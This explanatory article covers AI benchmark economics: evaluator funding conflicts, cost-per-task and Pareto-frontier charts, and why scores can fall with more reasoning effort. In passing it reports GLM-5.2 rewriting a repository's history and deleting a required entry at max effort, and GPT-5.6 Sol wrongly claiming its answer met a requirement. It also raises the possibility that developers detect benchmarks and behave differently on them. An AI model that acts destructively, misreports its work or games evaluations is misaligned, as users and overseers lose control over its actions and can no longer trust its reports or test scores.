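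Money clearly affected when the public learned of OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, because OpenAI could decide the timing. The September 2026 revisions of the Intelligence Index came a day after a disappointing result for OpenAI, but no published evidence connects them to a payment.

The most serious possibility is that an evaluator changes a score for a customer. No public evidence suggests that any of these evaluators has done so, and Epoch AI's test of Grok 4 offers some evidence against it. Epoch AI says that xAI paid for the test and provided computing credits, but that there was no confidentiality agreement and xAI had no control over publication. Grok 4 solved one of the 48 Tier 4 problems, or 2%. Eight of its attempts had network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally counted these as failures, though it could easily have found a reason to exclude them if it had wanted to please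 xAI.

Correcting a test can also help a sponsor, though less obviously. While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems, each worth 2.1 points. Regrading the first raised the scores of five entries and correcting the second raised two, all of them OpenAI models. The corrections look fair, because Epoch AI regraded earlier answers to the first problem and, for the second, reran every model that had scored above 10%. But evaluators who examine one company's answers more closely than others' may find more of the errors that hurt that company. OpenAI's models also led this test, which is an innocent reason to study their answers closely.

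### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

The bond market has had a similar conflict of interest for decades. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) used the gap between those dates as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that would earn S&P higher fees or had lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

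This is strong evidence because S&P changed its business model while Moody's kept the same one. A general improvement in borrowers' finances should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it would not explain why S&P caught up. The result is also worrying for AI evaluators, because the effect appeared in averages across many bonds, while any single rating would have looked defensible.

However, the comparison fails in two important ways. First, a rating agency can raise every borrower's grade, but only one model can be first on a leaderboard. If Artificial Analysis favoured OpenAI, it would hurt Anthropic, Google and its other potential customers, who all have the skills to notice. Second, borrowers pay for the rating itself, while Artificial Analysis says it sells only other services. That weakens the link between payment and score, though a customer could still threaten to take its business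 elsewhere.

Benchmark scores are also easier to check than bond ratings, which are forecasts that may take years to test. Anyone with enough money can rerun a public benchmark. Scores become harder to check as indices move to private test sets, as the Intelligence Index has done.

Current disclosures are too limited for researchers to copy the bond study, but they could do so if evaluators published when each developer became a customer and what it paid. Researchers could then check whether a developer's scores from one evaluator rose after it started paying that evaluator, compared with its scores from another evaluator that it didn't pay.

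### The case for taking the money

Testing has become expensive. Hill-Smith says that benchmarking cost the founders only hundreds of dollars at the start. By late 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, a typical reasoning model produced about 77 million tokens on one run of the index then in use, compared with 14 million for other models. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, one run would cost $770 for a reasoning model and $140 for other models, before any repeats. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company that discloses Ng's investment in Artificial Analysis, notes that startups and academic labs struggle to afford these tests.

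If benchmark makers refused all money from AI developers, there would be fewer independent tests. Epoch AI says it approached several potential funders for FrontierMath before partnering with OpenAI. A benchmark with a disclosed sponsor and a proper holdout set is better than no benchmark.

Cooperation with developers can also make scores more accurate. Network problems may have lowered Grok 4's score by several points, and Epoch AI had to test GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because of timeouts. Developers can help fix such faults and explain which settings suit their models. For Grok 4, Epoch AI followed xAI's advice on the maximum length of each answer. Following such advice gives the developer some influence over the set-up, but a test with the wrong settings doesn't measure the model fairly either.

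Evaluators also have a commercial reason to be honest. Companies subscribe to Artificial Analysis because they trust its figures, and many would probably leave if it were shown to have sold a score. Credit rating agencies also depended on their reputations, but S&P's ratings still rose after it began charging borrowers.

### Which safeguards can an outsider check?

The evaluators have adopted several safeguards, but most of them still require some trust:

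| Safeguard | What an outsider can verify |
| --- | --- |
| Published weights and methods | The whole calculation from test scores to index |
| Public test questions and answers | The scores, by paying to run the tests again |
| Public log of corrections | Which models gained, but not which errors nobody looked for |
| List of funders | Names, and sometimes amounts |
| Held-out problems | The published results, but not that the problems stayed secret |
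| Ban on buying results | Nothing without access to contracts and test records |
| Tests through unidentified accounts | Nothing unless the evaluator publishes the results |

The last safeguard addresses the risk that a developer will give an evaluator with special access a better model than the public gets. Artificial Analysis opens accounts that don't use its own web domain and repeats its intelligence and speed tests through them. Developers know about this "mystery shopper" policy, and Hill-Smith says none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat.

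The policy should discourage large substitutions, but it can't work before a model's release, when no public version exists. A developer could still recognise a well-known public benchmark from its questions, even under a different account name, and treat those requests differently. Small differences would also go unnoticed. If each index score has a 95% interval of ±1 point, two honest runs of the same model can easily differ by up to 1.4 points, and leads at the top are often about that size.

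Unidentified accounts also protect only against developers, not against an evaluator that favours a customer. An outside auditor could cover both risks by comparing a sample of raw results with the published scores, and by checking whether the evaluator favoured paying customers when choosing settings or correcting errors. The auditor would not have to publish the test questions or the customers' names. Artificial Analysis could take a cheaper step itself by publishing each model's score from the unidentified account next to the official one.

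## What does a chart of score against cost show?

A chart of score against cost shows how models compare on both at once. The score is usually on the vertical axis and the cost on the horizontal one, so the best deals are towards the upper left. A one-point lead matters less to a buyer if the leading model costs several times as much to run. For example, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra one point ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, but Astra cost $3.26 per task, compared with $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

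### How the cost axis works

AI companies charge by the token, with one price for input (what the model reads) and a higher one for output (what it writes, including its reasoning). An agent sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step, so the model reads the same text many times. Providers keep text they have already processed in a cache and charge much less for reading it again. The cost of a task is therefore

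cost = new input × input price + cached input × cache price + output × output price

Some providers also charge extra for putting text into the cache. For an imaginary task with a million input tokens, most of them cached, the two models' list prices give:

| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 50,000 | $0.50 (at $10 per million) | $0.10 (at $2) |
| Cached input | 950,000 | $0.95 (at $1) | $0.10 (at $0.10) |
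| Output | 10,000 | $0.50 (at $50) | $0.10 (at $10) |
| Total | | $1.95 | $0.30 |

Astra's prices are 5 times Sol's for new input and output, and 10 times for cached input. If both models used the same number of each type of token, Astra would cost between 5 and 10 times as much. It actually cost 4.5 times as much, so Sol must have used more tokens or had fewer of them in the cache.

Artificial Analysis calculates each model's cost per task by dividing the cost of each benchmark by its number of tasks, then averaging the results with the same weights as the index. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the prices are the developer's own or the median across providers. It takes the share of cached tokens from its live measurements of each model, not from the test run. Cost per task is therefore an estimate of what a customer would pay, and can differ from what Artificial Analysis paid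 to run the tests.

The weights strongly affect the average cost per task because some tasks are far more expensive than others. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task on the index but $17.79 per task on AA-Briefcase, which was not yet in the index. AA-Briefcase received a 15% weight in September. At that weight, it alone would contribute 0.15 × $17.79 = $2.67 to the average, more than the entire July figure.

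Costs, like scores, therefore can't be compared across versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's cost per task rose from $1.67 on version 4.1.1 to $3.26 on version 4.3.2, although its token prices stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 at max effort on version 4.1.1. Even its low setting cost $4.47 on version 5.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*.

### Why token prices mislead

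SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task, not cost per token, determines model pricing. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that Astra used only about a third as many on a separate index for coding agents. The two models therefore cost about the same per task on that index. On version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, however, Astra cost 1.6 times as much as Sol. A model can therefore be a good deal for one kind of work and a poor one for another, even though its token prices are the same.

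A price cut doesn't always make a model cheaper to use. Anthropic charged 75% less for cached input on Claude Fable 5.1 than on Claude Fable 5, which saved about $1.40 per task. But Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens, and Artificial Analysis found it cost 20% more per task.

Cached input is easy to overlook because it is cheap per token. Claude Fable 5.2 read 28.3 billion input tokens and wrote 275 million output tokens on the index at max effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At Anthropic's list prices, the output costs $11,000. The input would cost about $5,700 if all of it came from the cache and about $226,000 if none did.

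The cache price probably also explains part of the saving on GPT-6.2 Astra. 雷峰网's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* ("A close look at GPT-6.2 Astra") reports that the model cost nearly half as much per task as GPT-6 Astra, using 22% fewer tokens at a 20% lower price per token. Those two changes alone would reduce the cost by only 38% (0.78 × 0.80 = 0.62). OpenAI also cut the price of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, which could account for the rest.

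### Finding the Pareto frontier

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high and costs no more, and is better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. A reader can find it by sorting the models by cost and keeping each one that scores higher than all the cheaper ones.

The table compares score with cost for six models on version 4.1 of the index. The June figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the July figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

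| Model | Cost per task | Score | On the frontier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | $0.04 | 44 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | $0.99 | 55 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | $1.54 | 59 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | $1.80 | 56 | no, GPT-5.6 Sol dominates it |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | $2.03 | 61 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | $2.75 | 60 | no, Claude Opus 5 dominates it |

A buyer who cares only about cost and this index can ignore Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The choice among the other four depends on how much a higher score is worth to the buyer, which the chart can't show.

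Fable 5 was on the frontier in June because it had the highest score. It fell off when Opus 5 arrived, although Fable 5 itself had not changed. The two models are only a point apart, so a small chance variation in scores could have put Fable 5 back on the frontier. Because the frontier consists of the best scores at each price, the models on it are more likely than others to have scores raised by chance.

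In mid-November, OpenAI's models made up most of the frontier on version 5.0.1, and Artificial Analysis found that only Anthropic and Meta also had models on it.

### Which lines can a buyer move along?

Artificial Analysis joins the models on the frontier with a line, but no product exists halfway between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Switching from the first to the second means changing providers and perhaps rewriting prompts, and the new model may be worse at some of the buyer's tasks even though its average score is higher. A trend line through all the models shows that higher-scoring models tend to cost more, but not what would happen if a particular buyer spent more.

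A buyer who wants a score and cost between those of the two models can get closest by sending a random half of the tasks to each, which would give an average score of 49.5 at about $0.52 per task.

The effort levels of a single model do form a curve that a buyer can move along, because only one setting changes. On version 4.1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65 at xhigh for $2.72 per task and 66 at max for $3.76. The last point added $1.04 per task, an increase of 38%. The average cost at max, $3.76 divided by 66, is less than 6 cents a point, which greatly understates the cost of that last point.

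Claude Opus 5 had a similar curve on AA-Briefcase. Its rating was 1,693 at xhigh and 1,720 at max. According to The Decoder, xhigh cost $14.26 per task, so max cost 25% more. By the Elo formula, a 27-point lead means winning about 54 comparisons in 100. This may be worth paying for on an important report but probably isn't on routine work. (On some tests, the highest effort level even scores below the one before it.)

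### How the drawing can mislead

Some readers of the September charts complained that GPT-6 Astra appeared at six effort levels while almost all its rivals appeared only at maximum effort. This favours Astra because it gets six chances to be on the frontier, while those rivals get only one, at their most expensive setting.

The effort settings a chart includes can matter a lot, as Claude Fable 5.2 shows. At max effort it leads version 5.0.1 of the index with 65 points, but it costs $26.54 per task. Mowshowitz notes that at xhigh, one level lower, it scores 62, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A chart that includes only the max setting makes Fable 5.2 look like a model for people with very large budgets. If the chart also included xhigh, a buyer could see how much the last three points add to the cost, and which of the two models is cheaper at 62. One of OpenAI's launch charts plotted Fable 5.2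 at max, which Mowshowitz called comical.

Running a model at every setting is expensive, which gives testers a reason to leave some out. Even if all of its input had come from the cache, Fable 5.2's run at max would have cost about $16,700 at list prices. Plotting every model at one setting would be cheaper, but each developer defines "max" for itself, and one company's max can use far more tokens than another's. It is fairer to compare models at about the same cost or score.

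A logarithmic cost axis can also mislead. Equal distances on it stand for equal ratios, so the step from $0.04 to $0.40 per task is as wide as the step from $2.65 to $26.50. For a company with 10,000 tasks a month, the first step adds $3,600 to the monthly bill and the second adds $238,500. Charts usually use such an axis because a linear one that reached $26.54 would squeeze all the cheap models against the left edge. But a logarithmic axis makes large differences between expensive models look small, and a straight line between two models doesn't show the cost of splitting work between them. The line from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 passes through 49.5 points at $0.20. No model in the table scores that well at that price, and splitting tasks between the two to average 49.5 points costs $0.52 per task.

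Artificial Analysis also shades part of its charts and labels it the "most attractive quadrant". BigStupidJellyfish (2025) objects in the blog post *Minding your Quadrants* that there is no good reason to draw a boundary at the middle of an axis. For the models in the table above, a box covering scores over 50 and costs below $1.90 would contain Claude Opus 4.8, which no buyer should choose on these two measures. It would leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5, which are both on the frontier. The blogger recommends looking at the frontier instead of the quadrant, and Artificial Analysis now draws both.

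A published cost can also go out of date without a new test, because Artificial Analysis uses current list prices. Claude Fable 5 cost $3.25 per task in June and $2.75 in July, with the same score on the same version of the index. New measurements of how often its input came from the cache could explain the change.

Finally, cost per task leaves out time. Fable 5.2 needed 44 minutes per task at max, while the median for comparable models was 13. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. Someone waiting for the result might pay for it, but it would look like a worse deal on a chart of score against cost.

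### Cost per success

Cost per task is the price of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If a buyer can recognise a failure and try again, and each attempt has the same chance of success p, it takes 1/p attempts on average to get one success. So

cost per success = cost per attempt / p

With two imaginary models, the order can reverse:

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per attempt | $0.50 | $1.20 |
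| Success rate | 20% | 60% |
| Cost per success | $2.50 | $2.00 |
| Cost per success if each check costs $5 | $27.50 | $10.33 |

The strong model costs 2.4 times as much per attempt but succeeds three times as often, so each success is cheaper. The last row adds $5 for a person to check each attempt. This is much more than the tokens cost, so the success rate matters far more than the token price. With automatic checks, such as software tests, the token price matters more.

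The formula makes weak models look better than they are if their chances of success vary between tasks. A model that always solves the same 20% of tasks and never solves the others also has a success rate of 20%, but retrying the tasks it failed would gain nothing. The buyer would have to pay for another model or a person to do the remaining 80%.

Readers can't get this figure by dividing cost per task by the Intelligence Index, because the index also includes an Elo rating and a hallucination rate. Testers would need to publish the cost and success rate for each benchmark.

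### How fast does a given score get cheaper?

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. They took token prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider each time. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, then fitted the equation

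log(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. The coefficient c measures how the price of models with the same score changes over a year. With natural logarithms, a c of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, in a year.

The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

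| Benchmark | Yearly fall, main sample | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 times |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6 times |

A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the coding data don't even establish that prices fell. They cover only 19 models.

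High scores became cheaper faster than low ones. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a score in the top range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 in the lowest range. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. Their estimate allows for cheaper hardware and uses only open-weight models, which many companies can host in competition with each other.

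Meanwhile, running the best model of the day became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both trends can hold at once. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but setting a new record takes 100 times as many, the record costs 10 times as much.

Some of the progress on leaderboards therefore comes from higher spending. In the main sample for GPQA Diamond, a score of 50% would rise to about 79% in a year, but only to about 66% if the cost stayed the same. However, among the seven models that set records on the test, adjusting for cost does not change the trend. Seven models are too few to settle the question, but the finding depends on which models are in the sample.

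The estimate of 5 to 10 times also has weaknesses. The main sample keeps only models that improved on price or score, which helps explain why prices fall faster in it than across all models. Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that sensible buyers pick such models. They also left out some price increases, mostly from cheap providers dropping old models. If developers tuned small models to these well-known tests, the price of a given score fell faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

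Some other estimates are much higher. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk by George Cameron of Artificial Analysis, gives a fall of 10 to 100 times within six to eighteen months. A fall of 10 times in eighteen months is about 4.6 times a year, which is close to the estimate from Gundlach and colleagues. A fall of 100 times in six months would be 10,000 times a year, far beyond anything in their results.

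The cost of reaching a given score can still fall very quickly. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost, less than eleven weeks after Astra's launch. One pair of models from the same company can't establish a yearly rate, but a buyer who chose Astra from a chart in September and didn't look again would by then have been paying more than six times as much as necessary for the same score.

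## Why do scores sometimes fall as spending rises?

Most charts of score against cost slope upwards, because models usually score higher when more is spent on a task. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the collection of games without instructions, slope downwards. In the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. Such a curve is non-monotonic, meaning it doesn't always rise.

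ARC Prize ran the model at six effort levels in both harnesses. The costs are for a whole run of the test:

| Effort level | Standard: cost | Standard: score | Adapter: cost | Adapter: score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | $49,791 | 35.2% | $23,457 | 96.7% |
| low | $38,166 | 17.5% | $21,298 | 98.0% |
| medium | $48,090 | 38.6% | $19,285 | 98.4% |
| high | $40,705 | 54.8% | $18,817 | 99.9% |
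| xhigh | $37,317 | 59.3% | $18,147 | 98.4% |
| max | $26,098 | 62.7% | $17,332 | 98.6% |

### Why more reasoning cost less

The effort level affects how much Astra reasons before each action, but it doesn't fix the number of actions. The bill depends on both:

cost of a run = number of actions × average cost per action

According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions at higher effort, which meant fewer calls to the model and fewer tokens overall. The run at max effort cost 46% less than the one at medium. If max effort doubled the cost of each action, for example, Astra must have taken 73% fewer actions.

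The scoring rule makes the slope steeper. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that a level's score depends on how many actions the model took compared with a typical successful human player:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

A cap limits the reward for taking fewer actions than a person. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Extra actions therefore raise the cost and lower the score, even when the model solves the level.

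Failures are also expensive. The tester stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so a failed level can cost as much as five levels solved at human speed. Suppose a game has five levels, a person needs 20 actions for each, and the model plays at human speed until it gets stuck. Later levels count for more, so the results are:

| Levels solved | Actions used | Score for the game |
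| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 120 | 7% |
| 2 | 140 | 20% |
| 3 | 160 | 40% |
| 4 | 180 | 67% |
| 5 | 100 | 100% |

A near miss is the most expensive outcome, and a complete success costs no more than failing at the start. Astra's runs in the standard harness roughly follow this pattern. As scores increase from 17.5% to 62.7%, costs rise from $38,166 to $49,791 and then fall to $26,098. Low effort may have cost less than medium because a model that fails early never reaches the later levels.

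Long failures can't be the main explanation for the adapter runs, because Astra solved almost everything in them. Its costs fell by 26% between the none and max effort levels, so the games it solved must have cost less at max. Keeping its earlier reasoning also saved money. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level in both harnesses, and used 49% fewer tokens on them with the adapter.

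One odd result remains in the table, where Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort in the standard harness. A model with its hidden reasoning switched off may do more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the standard harness can carry forward. This is only a guess, and checking it would require the transcripts.

### Which settings are on the frontier?

In the standard harness, only max effort is on the Pareto frontier, because it has both the highest score and the lowest cost. With the adapter, max and high are both on it, because high scores 1.3 points more than max but costs $1,485 more. If a buyer can choose either harness, no standard run is on the frontier, because even the worst adapter run scores higher and costs less than the best standard one.

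High effort's place on the adapter frontier may be due to chance. The test has 55 games, each worth 1.8 points, so its 1.3-point lead over max is less than the value of one game. Failing the last level in two five-level games would lower a score by 1.2 points. If max scored higher in another run, it would be the only setting on the frontier.

With 55 games, the standard error of a score near 60% is at most about 6.5 points. If two settings' results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between them has about the same standard error. Max's 3.4-point lead over xhigh in the standard harness could easily be luck, but its 24-point lead over medium is too large to be luck. Max would stay on the frontier even if it scored slightly below xhigh, because it cost $11,000 less.

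### Seven causes and how to recognise them

Fewer actions and long failures explain most of Astra's curve, but other curves fall for different reasons. A chart alone rarely identifies the reason. The records of individual attempts usually can:

| Possible cause | Pattern that would identify it |
| --- | --- |
| Effort affects cost only indirectly | The number of steps falls as effort rises, and the score still rises with effort |
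| Failed attempts run long | Failures cost more than successes at the same effort level |
| Long reasoning replaces a right answer with a wrong one | The model is repeatedly right after short reasoning and wrong after long reasoning, without reaching any limit |
| Time, turn or context limits | More attempts end at a limit as effort rises, and a higher limit removes the fall |
| More steps bring more refusals or errors | Transcripts contain blocked requests, or late changes that spoil correct work |
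| The points belong to different models | Each model's own curve rises, and only the line between models falls |
| Chance | The fall disappears in repeat runs, and about as many tasks are gained as lost |

Several causes can act at once. For example, a model that reasons its way to a wrong plan may also take more steps and reach a limit.

### Reasoning away from the right answer

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) deliberately built tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. (Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering.) In one task, the prompt contains a statement like "You have an apple and an orange", irrelevant statements about probability, and the question of how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Another version uses irrelevant computer code instead, and each version has 2,500 questions.

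The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked the model for more or less reasoning. In the natural setup, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length, then compared the shortest answers with the longest.

Claude Opus 4 scored nearly 100% on the probability version without reasoning, but 85% to 90% with long reasoning. On the code version, its score fell to about 80%. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's score fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The simple answer often appeared in the models' written reasoning, which then returned to the distractions.

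The effect wasn't universal. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the probability version, and in the controlled setup it improved on the code version with more reasoning.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Including a few solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

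The controlled setup gives better evidence that long reasoning causes errors. In the natural setup, a model may write more because it is already confused, so the length could be a symptom. The results on logic puzzles fit this explanation. All the models did worse on their longest natural answers, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

These tasks were built to expose a weakness, so they show that it exists but not how common it is. Gema and colleagues also tested the models on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, where accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and such distractions may affect newer ones less.

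Training can also change how longer reasoning affects accuracy. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) tested models on questions about sound. Without further training, a model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer, and a model trained with standard reinforcement learning gained no clear benefit. When training rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. A version that was also penalised for unnecessary reasoning reached 77.1% with only about 35 to 40 reasoning tokens. Even a well-trained model can therefore reach a point where more reasoning stops helping.

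### Running out of time or steps

Thinking takes time, which can lower a model's score when the task continues while it thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tests models on 36 tasks in League of Legends, a real-time video game. GPT-6 Astra completed nine tasks at low effort, nine at medium and six at high. GPT-5.6 Sol went from five to four and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from two to none.

Together, the three models completed 16 tasks at low effort and 10 at high, a drop that could be due to chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of delay, according to the paper. But ARC-AGI-3 suggests that delay may matter, because its games wait for the player and Astra did much better at high effort than at low in the standard harness. Pausing League of Legends while the model reasons would test this directly, since the drop should disappear if delay is the cause.

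The evidence of a real fall is stronger in *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers. When effort rose from low to high, Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell from 13.5% to 3.0%, a drop of 10.5 points (95% interval 7.7 to 13.5). At high effort the model got stuck in repetitive reasoning, and 91.9% of its failed attempts reached the 20-step limit. Rerunning those failures with a 40-step limit would test whether the model needed more steps or would have kept looping.

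Of the ten models tested this way, only Gemini scored lower with higher effort. Five improved, and four showed no significant difference.

Technical limits can also make scores fall as spending rises, depending on how the tester counts unfinished tasks. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't complete ARC-AGI-2 at max effort because its requests kept timing out, so the organisation excluded the score. Under the policy in the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, unfinished tasks count as wrong, so the same timeouts would lower the score.

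### More steps, more ways to fail

A longer attempt also gives a model more opportunities to ruin a good answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight recent models on four benchmarks, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository. It passed at a lower effort level. At max effort, it did more checking but also rewrote the project's history and deleted an entry that the grader required, so it failed.

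More self-checking may not help if the model checks the wrong thing. At its highest effort level, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its answer to a DNA task met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed the grader's check of that requirement. Its low-effort answer passed. These are individual cases, and either could have gone differently in another run.

Refusals could also build up over a long attempt. If each step has a probability q of triggering a safety block that ends the task, the chance of getting through n steps is

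P(no block) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each step has a 0.2% chance of being blocked, a model gets through 50 steps about 90% of the time, but 150 steps only about 74% of the time. Real blocks depend on what the model is doing, so they aren't spread this evenly.

The available evidence on refusals compares models, not effort levels. Kan and colleagues report that safety blocks lowered the GDPx scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra itself refuses tasks that separate safety programs had blocked for GPT-6 Astra. Refusals can therefore lower the scores of expensive models on a cost chart, but we can't tell from GDPx whether the same model refuses more often when it works for longer.

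### Chance and mixed-up models

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence that more reasoning effort often fails to improve accuracy. They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. They tested four of the models at two levels of reasoning effort, which gave 36 comparisons across different benchmarks and harnesses. In 21 of these, the higher level produced equal or lower accuracy.

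According to the paper's abstract, more effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. This overstates the result, because the 21 cases include ties. If effort had no effect, roughly half the comparisons would show a drop and ties would add to that number, so 21 out of 36 is close to what one would expect. The range of effort was also narrow, since "high" for the Anthropic models meant a budget of 4,096 reasoning tokens. The study is good evidence that more effort didn't reliably help these agents, but not that it harmed them.

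A drop in a newer model's score can be just as uncertain. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort and 73 at xhigh. At xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. If each of those 13 tasks was equally likely to be lost or gained, a split at least this uneven would happen 58% of the time. The researchers ran each agent task only once per effort level. When they analysed four runs per task on another benchmark, successes turned into failures about as often as chance would predict.

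Small tests can produce a dip in the middle of a curve. *SWE-Test* (2026) measured how well GLM-5.1 found software flaws, with 60 attempts per setting. Without feedback, it scored 6.7% at low effort, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high, but the drop from low to medium was only from four successes to two.

Scores can also appear to fall as spending rises when a chart compares different models. On *CLASHarness*, models that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.70 across the ten models. Weaker models may need more tokens because they have more difficulty with the tasks. Raising the effort of a single model usually helped or made no difference, so the correlation is not a reason to turn the effort down.

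In OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra, Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. A line between the two points slopes down, but the points come from different models, so the line doesn't show how either would score with more time.

Token prices can also make scores fall as spending rises. In the study by Kapoor and colleagues, the most expensive run was on the cost frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens cost many times as much as GPT-5's, was on the frontier once when the researchers measured cost in dollars but three times when they measured it in tokens.

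### Where more computation reliably helps

In many other results, scores clearly rise with extra computation. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported testing o3 on the first ARC-AGI benchmark with 6 and with 1,024 attempts per puzzle. The 6-attempt run scored 75.7%. The 1,024-attempt run used 172 times the computation and scored 87.5%, according to a statement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes.

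Claude Opus 4.8 also improved at every step that ARC Prize could measure:

| Effort level | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| high | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| max | 92.5% | $2.33 | – | – |

Most of the benefit came from going from low to medium. On ARC-AGI-1, going from high to max more than doubled the cost and raised the score by half a point.

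Agents can benefit even more from extra reasoning. On *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 11 of 20 five-task episodes at low effort and all 20 at high. In a harder version, it went from 2 to 18. Its token costs hardly changed, because reasoning helped it avoid failed searches. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5, the other model in the comparison, used more tokens per solved task at low effort than at medium or high.

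Feedback may help a model benefit from extra effort. With feedback, GLM-5.1's score in *SWE-Test* rose from 25.0% at low effort to 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. But on other tasks, spending more seems to achieve little. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analysed 140 agent runs and found that effort clearly changed how many resources an agent used, but that within each agent, higher cost didn't consistently go with better results.

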